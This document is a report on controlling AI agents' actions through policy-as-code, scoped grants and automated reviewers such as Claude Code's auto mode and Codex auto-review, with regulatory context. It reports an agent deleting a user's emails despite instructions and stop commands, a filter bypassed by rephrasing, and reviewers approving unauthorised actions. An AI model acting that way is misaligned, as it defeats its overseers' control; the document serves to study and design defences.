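Either order can work if whoever writes the rules knows which one applies. Docker tells users to narrow or remove an allow rule where they want confirmation. In Claude Code, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, so an administrator who blocks all commands for Amazon's cloud can't exempt the harmless one that lists files. The danger is greatest when a team copies rules from one product to another and assumes the words mean the same thing.

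When a request matches no rule, the system can either refuse it or ask a person. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones, and sending everything else to a person. This keeps work moving when the rules have gaps, but it produces more requests for approval and fails when nobody is on duty. For unattended work, Docker offers a mode that runs the calls that its software labels as safe and, without asking, refuses any other call that no rule covers.

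When a Cedar policy produces an error, the engine skips it. The designers considered refusing every request instead, but then an error in one new policy could stop an application that had worked well with 100 others. However, skipping a prohibition can allow a request that it should have blocked. Suppose the hospital forbids payments to recently changed accounts, and one supplier's record has no date for the last change. The missing date causes an error, so the engine skips the prohibition and allows the payment under the general permission for payments under $10,000.

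The hospital can prevent this in two ways. Cedar reports errors along with its decision, so the enforcement point can refuse any payment whose evaluation produced one. The policy's author can also move the date condition into the permission. If the date is missing, the permission then doesn't apply and Cedar denies the payment by default.

### A rule for the hospital's agent

The following Rego policy covers the accounts-payable agent. Lines beginning with # are comments.

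```rego
package hospital.agent

# Refuse whatever no rule below covers.
default decision := "refuse"

# Reads run freely.
decision := "allow" if input.action == "read"

# A payment runs alone if a current grant covers it.
decision := "allow" if {
    input.action == "pay"
    granted
}

# Any other payment waits for a witness.
decision := "ask" if {
    input.action == "pay"
    not granted
}

# Every change of bank details waits for a witness.
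decision := "ask" if input.action == "change_bank_details"

granted if {
    some g in data.grants
    g.agent == input.agent                   # it belongs to this agent
    g.revoked == false                       # nobody has withdrawn it
    time.now_ns() < g.expires_ns             # it has not expired
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= g.max_payment            # here $10,000
    g.spent + input.amount <= g.max_total    # here $50,000
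    data.suppliers[input.supplier].days_since_account_change >= 30
}
```

"Input" refers to the request, and "data" refers to records the hospital keeps for the decision point. Unrestricted reads are reasonable here only because the agent can reach nothing but invoices and supplier records. A policy for patient files would need much tighter rules on reading.

The agent asks to open an invoice from a catering company. The action is "read", so the decision is "allow", and the enforcement point fetches the document.

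**Paying $8,000.** The agent then asks to pay the caterer, whose bank account has not changed for three years. The agent has spent $31,000 under a grant that runs until Friday. The payment is below $10,000 and would bring the total to $39,000, so every condition under "granted" is true. The enforcement point pays and adds $8,000 to the running total. It has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two $10,000 payments then arrived together, each would appear to bring the total to $49,000, and the agent would spend $59,000 in all.

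When the forged email arrives, the agent asks to change the surgical supplier's account number. The policy returns "ask", whatever grants the agent holds, so the request goes to the controller. The controller telephones the number already on file and learns that the supplier sent no such email.

If the controller approved the change by mistake, the $240,000 payment would still exceed the limit and wait for a witness. If a thief sent a smaller invoice, the payment would fail the 30-day condition. If a supplier's record had no date, the lookup would be undefined, so the grant would not cover the payment and the policy would again return "ask". For an action the policy doesn't mention, such as a refund, it would return "refuse".

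Split payments can still avoid human review. Three payments of $8,000 all pass, even if together they settle a single $24,000 invoice that the hospital wanted a person to review. The weekly total limits the damage but doesn't detect the splitting. The limits in this example are illustrative, and choosing good ones is harder than writing them in Rego.

### Just-in-time grants in place of standing access

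The grant in this example is a just-in-time grant, which gives permission when a task needs it and ends soon afterwards. The alternative is standing access, which would let the agent pay suppliers on any day of the year, even if it only needs to on Thursdays. An accounts clerk might request the grant when a batch of invoices is ready. The system checks that the clerk is allowed to request it, sets the limits and starts the countdown to expiry.

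A grant should name the actions and resources it covers. Yan describes two systems that work at this level of detail. Progent generates rules about which tools an agent may use and with which arguments, and Conleash reuses an earlier approval only within stated boundaries for the tool and its arguments. Yan's own software is coarser. It labels each tool once, by what the tool can do in general, so a payment tool gets the same label whether the agent tries to send $8 or $240,000.

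A grant needs a limit on each payment and a limit on the total. The grant described at the start allows up to $10,000 for each existing supplier until Friday. If the software enforces this as $10,000 per payment with no total, an agent that made one such payment a second would spend $36 million in an hour. A total limit of $50,000 would stop it after five payments.

Expiry protects mainly against stolen credentials. If an agent needs access for two hours a week, just-in-time grants are active about 1.2% of the time, so a thief who gets the credential at a random moment will usually find it inactive. Expiry is much less useful against a forged invoice, because the agent processes the invoice during those two hours, so the grant's limits on scope and amount have to contain the damage.

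Revocation ends a grant early, for instance when the clerk notices something odd. How quickly it takes effect depends on the design. Some systems issue a signed token that any server can verify without consulting a central list, so the token keeps working until it expires. If it lasts 15 minutes, an agent making one payment a second could make up to 900 payments after someone tried to stop it. The hospital's policy looks up the grant for every request, so revocation applies from the next payment, provided the decision point has the current list. If the decision point uses a copy that refreshes every five minutes, revocation may take up to five minutes to apply.

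None of this helps if the agent keeps its old access, so the hospital has to cancel the agent's permanent password to the bank and search for forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS. It also has to control renewals, because issuing a new grant whenever the agent requests one amounts to standing access. One sensible arrangement is to issue the first grant of the week automatically under the rules and send any further request to a manager, though that manager still doesn't witness the payments that follow.

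Other limits can surround the grant. Huang and Zhou describe nested containment, which sets separate boundaries on the agent's process, files, network connections, request rate and budget. The hospital's bank could add a daily limit on the account, which would still hold if someone misconfigured the decision point. Each extra boundary also prevents the agent from doing some useful work, and Huang and Zhou regard finding the tightest workable set as the central difficulty.

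### The deleted inbox

Many people try to limit an agent by telling it what not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, found that this gives little protection. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and can manage email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a real inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* quotes the rest of her instruction: "don't action until I tell you to".

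The agent began deleting messages. Yue told it twice to stop, in different words, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The instructions that had worked in the test failed on the real inbox because it was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the conversation and the data the agent reads. When the window fills up, the agent's software compresses the older text, a step called compaction. Yue's instruction was in that older text, and compaction dropped or changed it so that the agent no longer followed it. The small test inbox probably never filled the window, so weeks of good results would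 not have exposed this failure.

To be enforced, "ask first" had to be a setting in software outside the model. OpenClaw has such settings for commands on the host computer. The owner can block all commands, allow only listed ones or allow everything, and can separately choose when the agent must ask. A single request can make the asking rule stricter but can't relax it. By default, though, OpenClaw runs these commands without approval when it has one trusted owner. The published accounts don't give Yue's settings, and command approval would have helped only if the agent deleted the mail through such a command. A credential that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have been a surer protection, because it would have prevented deletion even if the agent lost all its instructions.

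Yan uses the incident to argue that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Anthropic draws the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions affect what the model tries to do and permission rules determine what the software allows. Even if the agent retains the instruction, an email in the inbox could contain text that tells it to ignore its owner. OpenClaw's guidance warns that any untrusted content can carry hostile instructions, even if only the owner can send the agent messages. It recommends hard enforcement wherever the damage would be unacceptable.

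An IBM team demonstrated the difference within one system. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, gave an agent a filter on users' requests and a separate approval gate on its actions. The filter blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The team then simulated an attacker who got past the filter by rephrasing the request, and the agent wrote code to delete a database. Before the code could run, the software scanned it for sensitive operations, found one and paused for a person to review it. The gate still worked because the agent had to call a sensitive operation however the request was worded.

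Shlomov and colleagues also found that their policies made agents more useful. One open model's success rate on 27 insurance tasks rose from 75% to 100%. This is some reassurance for managers who expect rules to get in the way, but it is weak evidence about the approval gate. Several of the policies add guidance to the model's prompt or tool descriptions, which probably explains much of the gain.

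After the deletions, Yue's agent promised to make her request a permanent rule and wrote it into its memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, so the change may have helped. But the rule works only if the model reads and follows it, and since the agent can write to the file, it can presumably remove the rule.

### Changing the rules

An edit to the policy can do more harm than any single payment. If someone raises the grant's limit from $10,000 to $1,000,000 and increases the total to match, the agent can make payments of up to $1,000,000 without human approval, and the log will show each one as correctly authorised. A thief who can edit the policy doesn't need to deceive the controller. The hospital should therefore treat each edit as a privileged action that one person proposes and another approves. NIST's CM-5(4), the dual-authorization control for system changes, applies here.

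Policy-as-code makes this review practical because the rules are text. The version-control system shows the reviewer which lines changed, who changed them and when. A dangerous edit can still look like tidying. For example, deleting the last condition under "granted" removes only one line, but it allows payments under $10,000 to any newly changed account.

Tests catch edits of this kind. A test states a request and the answer it must produce:

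```rego
test_bank_change_needs_witness if {
    decision == "ask" with input as {
        "agent": "ap-agent",
        "action": "change_bank_details"
    }
}
```

The hospital would want similar tests on both sides of each limit. A payment of exactly $10,000 should pass and one of $10,000.01 should wait. Other tests would cover an expired grant, a revoked one, a supplier with no date and an action that nobody has defined. The software that installs new rules should reject any version that fails a test. Whoever edits the policy can also edit the tests, so a reviewer should be most suspicious of a change to both.

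Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the hospital can also run last month's requests through the old and new policies and list every request whose answer changed. The reviewer can then question an edit described as cosmetic if it would have released 40 payments that previously waited. Cedar's tools can check Cedar policies against a schema, which describes the expected data, to catch misspelt field names before they cause errors.

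Approving a policy doesn't guarantee that the approved version is running. A hospital updating several decision points could miss one, as Knight Capital's technician missed the eighth server. Each decision point should report a hash of the rules it has loaded, and the log should record that hash with every decision.

The records that the rules depend on need protection too. In the hospital's policy, anyone who can edit "data.grants" can raise a limit without changing the code, and anyone who can backdate a supplier's last account change can bypass the 30-day condition. The agent must not have write access to either record, and changes by staff need the same second approval as changes to the rules.

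Approval screens can also change the policy without making that obvious. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, it often offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for future sessions in the same project. This is convenient for a programmer who runs the same tests repeatedly. On a payment screen, a hurried controller could use the same button to approve one $240,000 transfer and all later ones, without a second reviewer or any tests of the new rule. Claude Code also has managed settings, which an organisation controls centrally and users can't override. The hospital should keep its payment rules in something equivalent and leave the button off the controller's screen.

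## The case for automated reviewers in place of a waiting human

People press "don't ask again" because coding agents prompt for permission so often, usually for something routine like running a test. Claude Code's users were accepting 93% of its permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

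A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer will approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 are harmless. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they do object when asked about something substantial. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

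Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are harder to explain away. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules covered either every command or an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same habits among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python".

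Advocates of automated review therefore compare it with actual human reviewers, many of whom have stopped reading the approval prompts or turned them off. They propose having a separate model review most actions and people handle the exceptions. Boredom doesn't affect a model's reviews, however many requests it processes. In a study Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than the company's classifier did.

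Some customers had the same idea independently. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Zhou shelved it when Anthropic released its own version.

### How Anthropic's auto mode decides

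In auto mode, most actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code applies written rules first, so a deny rule blocks an action outright and an "ask" rule still requires a person's approval. It then allows actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the agent's working folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a second model that acts as the reviewer. Claude Code suspends the broad Python rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

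The design that Anthropic published in March has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly blocked, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

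The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it removes the agent's commentary and the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from arguing for approval and to keep hostile text on web pages from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic tried leaving this material in, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent overstepped.

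Auto mode is built for programming, but a payment reviewer designed the same way would handle the hospital's forged email fairly well. It would receive the clerk's instruction to pay this week's invoices and the agent's proposal to change a supplier's account number, with nothing to show that anyone had asked for the change. It would not receive the email, which the controller can read and might find convincing. However, the reviewer could not determine whether the agent had copied an account number from the hospital's own records or from a stranger's message. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in auto mode, where the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

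To clear a blocked action, a user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Telling Claude Code "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of some code, doesn't clear the action unless the user also names the branch. The classifier treats "wait until I review" as a reason to block. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the block can be lost if the instruction is removed by compaction (summarizing earlier messages to save space). Compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction in this way while an agent was working on her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

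When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run. Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier returns no verdict.

Delegation between agents needs its own check. When one agent hands work to another, its instructions take the place of a user's, so any task it passes on looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with the person's original request.

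### How OpenAI's auto-review decides

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run routine commands without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that review begins when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, such as to reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside those folders or open a new website. A second Codex agent then answers the request in place of the user, and the sandbox's boundaries don't change.

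This reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It reads a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool results and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. In the hospital, such a reviewer could check when the supplier's account last changed, but it would probably read the forged email too. The two companies have made different choices about whether a reviewer should see the agent's explanation, the same question that divided AWS from Kodathala and colleagues.

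After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer also examines the retry, and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

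### Interruptions, approvals and output

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

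Reviewing the 720 requests at a minute each would take a person 12 hours, and reviewing the three would take three minutes. As with written rules, reviewers can spend the time saved on the exceptions, which is probably the best practical argument for automated review.

OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Anthropic interprets as a sign of reflexive clicking. The two products send different kinds of requests for review, so these rates don't show which reviewer is more careful. The useful measure is how many of the 713 approved actions should have been refused, which an approval rate doesn't show.

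Anthropic's production figures date from August 2026. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Among business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Some of that gap may reflect who adopted auto mode, since heavy users have the most to gain from fewer prompts.

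Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

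Anthropic also commissioned the other safety tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newer models through hidden instructions succeeded. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

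The customers Vorwerck interviewed still keep people involved at certain points. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set it not to approve messages to other people. At Gusto, which serves small businesses, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a refusal. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, turns auto mode off when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems and wrote in March that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement" for that review. By that standard, a person would still need to witness the hospital's $240,000 payment.

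### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July, and from 14 August it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

*Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (Classmethod) records that until July, users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds needed a special setting to make auto mode available. In August, enterprise and cloud customers still had to choose it. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, which *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described by 28 September, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan and provider. Administrators can turn it off or set another default,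 and automated runs with nobody present start in manual mode.

Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are an exception because their sessions start in manual mode. Staff can still switch to auto mode unless an administrator disables it, so a hospital that wants a person to approve every change can't rely on the default alone.

OpenAI has been more cautious about its default. Its Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, advises users to start with the setting that asks for their approval. Users must enable auto-review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it.

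Many companies store and review their code on GitHub. Since September 2026, its automated reviewer, Copilot, has been able to give an approval that counts towards the number a project requires before it accepts a change (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Where a project requires one approval, Copilot can take the place of a second person. The feature is off by default, and new edits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's.

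### Requests with unstated limits

Critics point out that an automated reviewer has to work out what the user meant, which people often leave unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this problem called AmPermBench, with 128 requests for routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open how far the agent may go. An answer key lists what the agent may change.

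Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code's agent ambiguous requests. It made 253 changes in response, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far. More than a third of all the changes never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't review edits to project files. Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17% figure, since they made the requests ambiguous on purpose.

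Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the limits of the request. The team then resubmitted the recorded actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating its limits.

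| Test | Actions wrongly approved | Actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real cases from Anthropic's staff (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review, synthetic oversteps and real requests (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Three products, ambiguous requests, resubmitted (Yang and colleagues) | 67–92% | 10–42% |
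| The same actions with limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The improvement in the last row is the best answer to the critics. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could be expected to enforce those rules, including a colleague brought in as a witness. But the user who typed the request knows whose files they meant, so asking the user has a real advantage on this kind of question.

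A more capable reviewer didn't reliably make up for the missing information. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger model, it wrongly approved 82 of 84 actions instead of 77. In a common test across several models, the team also showed the reviewer what the agent's tools had returned and details such as who owned each item. This cut wrong blocks from 25% to 16%, but it reduced wrong approvals only when the request stated its limits, in which case they fell from 9% to 1%. Stating the limits also helped the agents, none of which proposed an action that broke those limits in 384 fresh runs.

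These results are probably close to the best case. Yang and colleagues took complete and correct limits from the answer key, whereas a busy manager will forget some. They also didn't test anyone trying to deceive the reviewer. Once an organisation can state a limit exactly, it often doesn't need a model to enforce it. Ordinary software can apply a scoped grant such as "existing suppliers, up to $10,000 each, until Friday" every time. A model is more useful for limits that are hard to write as a rule, such as requiring an invoice to belong to the job the clerk described.

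Even when the limits are stated, a reviewer can notice that an action lacks permission and approve it anyway. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible. Anthropic found in March that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A hospital would want the reviewer to block any action that lacks permission, however small or reversible, because a thief can take a lot of money in small payments.

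### Similar models in both roles

Critics also object that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used one model for both roles. Claude Code may fall back on the model already running the session if its usual classifier model isn't available.

An automated reviewer's value, like a human witness's, depends on how often it misses this particular agent's mistakes. If one in every 100 payments the agent proposes is bad, a reviewer that misses 10% of the bad ones lets through one bad payment per 1,000 proposed, and a reviewer that misses 60% lets through six, even though both may score equally well on a general test.

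Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two roles differ even when the models are similar. The main agent has to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic's classifier also works from different information, because it doesn't receive the agent's arguments. Claude Code now lets organisations go further and choose a different model for the classifier.

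These are reasonable precautions, but the published error rates don't show how much they reduce shared mistakes. When Yang and colleagues gave the same ambiguous cases to nine models, the share of wrong approvals ranged from 29% to 87%, so the choice of model matters. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. They recommend additional monitoring because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

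A last objection is that nobody can hold a model to account for a payment it approved. Codex can export a log of its approval decisions, which at least makes it possible to reconstruct what happened (OpenAI, 2026). In Kunsman's view, whoever runs the agent remains responsible. A hospital that wants a named person to approve every change of bank details can keep an "ask" rule for that action and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.

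## What financial and healthcare rules require

A hospital that requires a controller to approve every change of bank details may be following a statute, a contract or its own finance manual. The difference matters if someone proposes letting software decide instead, because a finance director can quickly rewrite the manual, but the hospital cannot waive a statute.

Statutes and regulations bind every organisation they cover, while private standards usually bind through contracts. A shop that takes card payments, for example, promises its bank to follow the card industry's security rules. Guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice. Ignoring it is not in itself a breach, but an examiner may ask why. An organisation's own policy can also gain legal weight. If a listed hospital chain tells its auditor that a controller approves each large payment, it must be able to show that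 the controller did.

Most of the laws discussed below require the organisation to limit access, authorise transactions in some form and keep records. Very few require a person to approve a specific action before it takes effect. Those requirements are narrow, most concern drugs, and none covers the hospital's $240,000 payment.

### Authorising a company's payments

Companies often cite section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as the reason for approval steps in their accounting departments. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Each year, management must assess whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion. The section covers companies that file annual reports with the SEC, so it applies to a publicly traded hospital chain but usually not to a charitable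 hospital.

Section 404 does not list the controls a company must have. The SEC's rules define internal control partly as reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. A provision that Congress added to the securities laws in 1977 requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". The controller's approval of a $240,000 payment is a specific authorisation. A rule that lets the agent pay existing suppliers up to $10,000 each is a general authorisation if management adopted it. On a plain reading, a scoped grant can therefore satisfy the 1977 provision just as a witness can.

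The SEC requires management to use a recognised framework for the yearly assessment, and most US companies use one from COSO, a private committee of accounting and finance associations. COSO's framework tells management to separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, to choose alternative controls. An auditor would ask about an agent that can both edit supplier records and release payments. The company could add a second approver or point to another control, such as an automatic hold on payments to new accounts.

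Under AS 2201, the standard that auditors follow for this work, auditors generally expect an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person, as long as the company also controls changes to the software. That reasoning suits a written rule much better than an automated reviewer, which may give a different result when an invoice is worded differently.

Under AS 2201, how serious a weakness is also depends on what could go wrong, whether or not anything has. At a chain with $10 billion in annual revenue, $240,000 is 0.0024% of that revenue and would not distort the accounts. But an agent that could redirect payments to any supplier might still be a serious weakness, even if it had never done so. Management has to keep evidence that supports its assessment. For an approval gate, that would sensibly include the rules in force, the names of the people who changed them and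 a record of each decision.

The federal security guidelines for national banks, which are based on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, list dual control, separation of duties and background checks for staff with access to customer information. A bank must consider whether each measure is appropriate and adopt those it concludes are, so it can comply without dual control if it has good reasons to prefer another safeguard.

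A business that declines a second approver can bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer, even if no law required that approver. In March 2010, thieves used a stolen password to send $440,000 from Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property sales, to an account in Cyprus. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered a system in which a second user approved each transfer, and Choice had turned it down in writing. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states use to govern such transfers, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can leave the customer with the loss from an unauthorised transfer. A federal appeals court ruled for BancorpSouth in 2014.

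A hospital that switched off dual approval to suit its agent would run the same risk. It would be in a weaker position still if it paid the forged invoice, because it would have authorised the payment itself. The rules on unauthorised transfers would then probably give it no claim against the bank, however many people had approved the payment.

### Card keys and stock orders

PCI DSS, the payment card companies' security standard, requires two people for a very specific task. Under Requirement 3.7.6, staff who manually handle unencrypted cryptographic keys that protect stored card data must use split knowledge and dual control, so that nobody can know or use the whole key alone.

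A hospital that stores patients' card numbers may have to follow this rule, but it can avoid the manual procedure by using a tamper-resistant device that generates and loads the keys without exposing them to staff. Dual control is then unnecessary, because its purpose here is to compensate for the risk of letting people handle the keys.

PCI DSS is a contractual standard for most businesses, but Nevada law requires companies that accept cards to comply with it. The standard also requires authorised parties to document their approval before anyone changes a system component in the live card environment, so a coding agent may write the new code, but someone with authority must accept it.

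Stock trading rules, by contrast, require automated checks rather than human approval. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker's controls must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, falls outside set limits on price or size, or appears to duplicate another order. The SEC explained that these checks must run automatically before the order reaches the market, so having a person approve each order by hand would not satisfy the rule. Knight Capital's 4 million trades in 45 minutes illustrate why the SEC wanted software to do the checking.

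People still have defined jobs under the rule. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the settings and conduct a documented review of the controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after trades, which makes them monitors rather than witnesses. The rule is the clearest case in financial law of deciding in advance, since staff choose the thresholds and software makes every individual decision.

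### What regulators told financial firms about agents in 2026

Congress, the card companies and the SEC wrote those rules before anyone had an agent that could release payments. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, said it would consider whether agents' payments required new or different regulation, Payment Expert (2026) reported. The FCA normally applies its existing rules to new technology, but it was unclear who consents to a transaction, and who is liable for it, when an agent starts it on a customer's behalf.

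In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, had suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more than keeping a human in the loop.

Under Britain's senior managers regime, a firm names an accountable executive for each major area of its business. A regulator can penalise that executive if the firm breaks a rule in the area and the executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The head of payments can be accountable for a million transfers without having seen any of them. Accountability gives the executive a strong reason to install good controls, but it doesn't hold a suspicious transfer until somebody has telephoned the customer, so a bank could reasonably want that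 check as well.

#### The FSB's draft and the industry's reply

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, lists 12 practices from which firms that use AI can choose. The practices are not binding, and following them does not excuse firms from local law. One option is human approval of every decision, which the draft suggests where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. Firms may instead have people step in only when the software reports low confidence, or let an agent work on its own within set limits. They may also use a kill switch that stops the system.

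The draft is more specific about agents that move money, especially customers' money. Its suggested controls include human approval or dual authorization above a certain value, audit trails, and a ban on direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out what the agent proposes. The ban would add a human step to every payment, regardless of size, but the value limit alone would not cover the change of bank details.

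The draft also suggests that firms look into cases where staff approve everything an agent recommends, and that they reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. The FSB suggests that the people who built a system should not monitor it after its release.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, replied on 21 July. GFMA (2026) supported the draft overall but asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that, for low-risk uses, alerts, automated controls and independent tests could work better than manual reviews that add nothing. It also wanted firms to decide which uses are important enough to need stronger controls.

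GFMA's members would bear the cost of any mandatory review, so the request is unsurprising. But GFMA also proposed a demanding test, which judges oversight by whether it works in practice rather than whether a review step formally exists. A bank held to that test could drop a useless approval, but it would have to show that its remaining approvals stop bad payments, perhaps by planting a few errors each month and counting how many its reviewers catch.

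In another reply, Foveal Risk Advisory pointed out that the draft treats human oversight as a firm's internal matter and does not address consumers' payment rights when an agent acts. A bank can follow every suggestion in the draft and still leave a customer unsure who will repay a mistaken transfer.

#### The October version

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October and strengthened the part on agents. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and supervise higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB attributed the change to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks. For a bank, a trigger might be a first payment to an account, a change to a customer's telephone number or a transfer above $50,000.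 Each of these could be an "ask" rule in a policy language, so the guidance is compatible with policy-as-code.

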